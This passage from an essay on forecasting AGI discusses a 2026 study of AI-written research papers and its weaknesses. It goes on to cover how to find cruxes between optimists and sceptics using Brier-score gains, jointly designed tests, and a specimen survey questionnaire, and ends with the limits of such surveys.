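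The study has other weaknesses that a larger survey should avoid. David Africa was one of the 12 forecasters and also graded one of the papers, and both graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The study covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the group plans to repeat the exercise regularly, which would allow it to score forecasters over time.

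### Cruxes and tests that opponents set together

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find cruxes in the debate about AI risk by asking experts to draw simplified networks of events that would change their forecasts.

One measure of a crux is how much knowing its answer would improve a respondent's expected Brier score, where lower is better. The respondent who gave AGI a 50% chance if laboratories close the gap and 10% if they don't has an overall forecast of 26% and an expected score of 0.192. Knowing whether the gap had closed would improve this to 0.154, a gain of 0.038. For the respondent who gave 30% and 25%, the gain is only 0.0006, so the question is more than 60 times as informative for the first respondent. An improbable event is also a poor crux, even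 if it would change the forecast a lot. A result with a 2% chance that would raise a forecast from 26% to 90% gives a gain of only about 0.008.

The best question for two people who disagree is one whose answer would affect both their views. If they disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, for example, the question could be whether by 2028 an agent will work clearly better in its sixth month on a job than in its first.

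| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent improves | 70% | 20% |
| AGI by 2035 if it improves | 75% | 30% |
| AGI by 2035 if it does not | 25% | 5% |
| AGI by 2035 overall | 60% | 10% |

The two respondents start 50 points apart. They will be 20 points apart if the agent fails to improve, but still 45 points apart if it improves, so the sceptic must have some other reason for doubt, and the survey should ask for it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also suggests having each person take their opponent's list of relevant events and fill in their own probabilities. This can show whether the two disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

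Once opponents have found a shared crux, they can design the test together. They need to agree beforehand on the system, its harness and budget, the judges, the threshold for success, and what each side will conclude from either result, so that neither can easily dismiss the outcome. Normal Tech's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reports that CRUX, the group that ran the 2026 study, deliberately includes people with different expectations about AI. In the group's first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store.

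Continual learning would suit this treatment well. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which strong models from early 2026 could write notes on a complex board game but did not improve over 30 attempts. An optimist could reply that the notes were badly designed, but not if the optimist had chosen the note-taking software and the sceptic had chosen the game.

### A specimen questionnaire

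The questionnaire would begin with the fixed definition of AGI, the rules for judging it, and the list of six options: learning from the results of one's own actions, retaining what is learned after release, contact with the physical world, dependable know-how, a new network design, and today's methods with ten times the computing power. Each option needs a short description of what would count as achieving it.

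1. What is the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045?
2. What is the simplest task that you are at least 95% sure no AI system will do by the end of 2028, with any software and up to $1,000 per attempt? How could a judge tell, and which option on the list best explains the failure?
3. Here are five pairs from the list. In each pair, which would raise the chance of AGI by 2035 more if a laboratory achieved it tomorrow and nothing else changed?
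4. Which one option matters most? What percentage of the other respondents will choose each option?
5. For the option you chose, what is the chance that laboratories achieve it by 2030? What is the chance of AGI by 2035 if they do, and if they don't?
6. What result by the end of 2028 would halve your confidence in that choice, and how likely is it?
7. What is the chance of each of these 20 events in the next 12 months? (The list would include benchmark scores, and whether an agent's paper earns an acceptance from researchers who have worked on the same question.)
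8. Who employs you, do you hold shares in an AI company, have you used unreleased models, and how many hours did you spend working with AI agents last month?

The quiz on current systems would come last so that it does not influence the other answers. Every six months, the same people would answer questions 1, 4, 5 and 7 again. The organisers would publish everyone's scores under code names.

### What it still could not settle

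Survey respondents cannot choose an idea that nobody has had yet. A 2016 survey could not have listed the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Yudkowsky makes a related argument that knowing AGI is decades away would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get, and that nobody is likely to know this until almost all the pieces have been found.

Yudkowsky also argues that progress depends on the people who know the most, while a survey mostly records what typical researchers know. The most important respondent may be one person at a company who has seen a method work but cannot say so. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can be wrong about how far away it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later.

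Half of the conditional answers will go untested. If laboratories solve continual learning by 2030, nobody will find out what would have happened if they hadn't. Respondents can also correctly predict a failure but misidentify its cause. High scores would show whose forecasts to trust, but finding the cause would take experiments that change one thing at a time.
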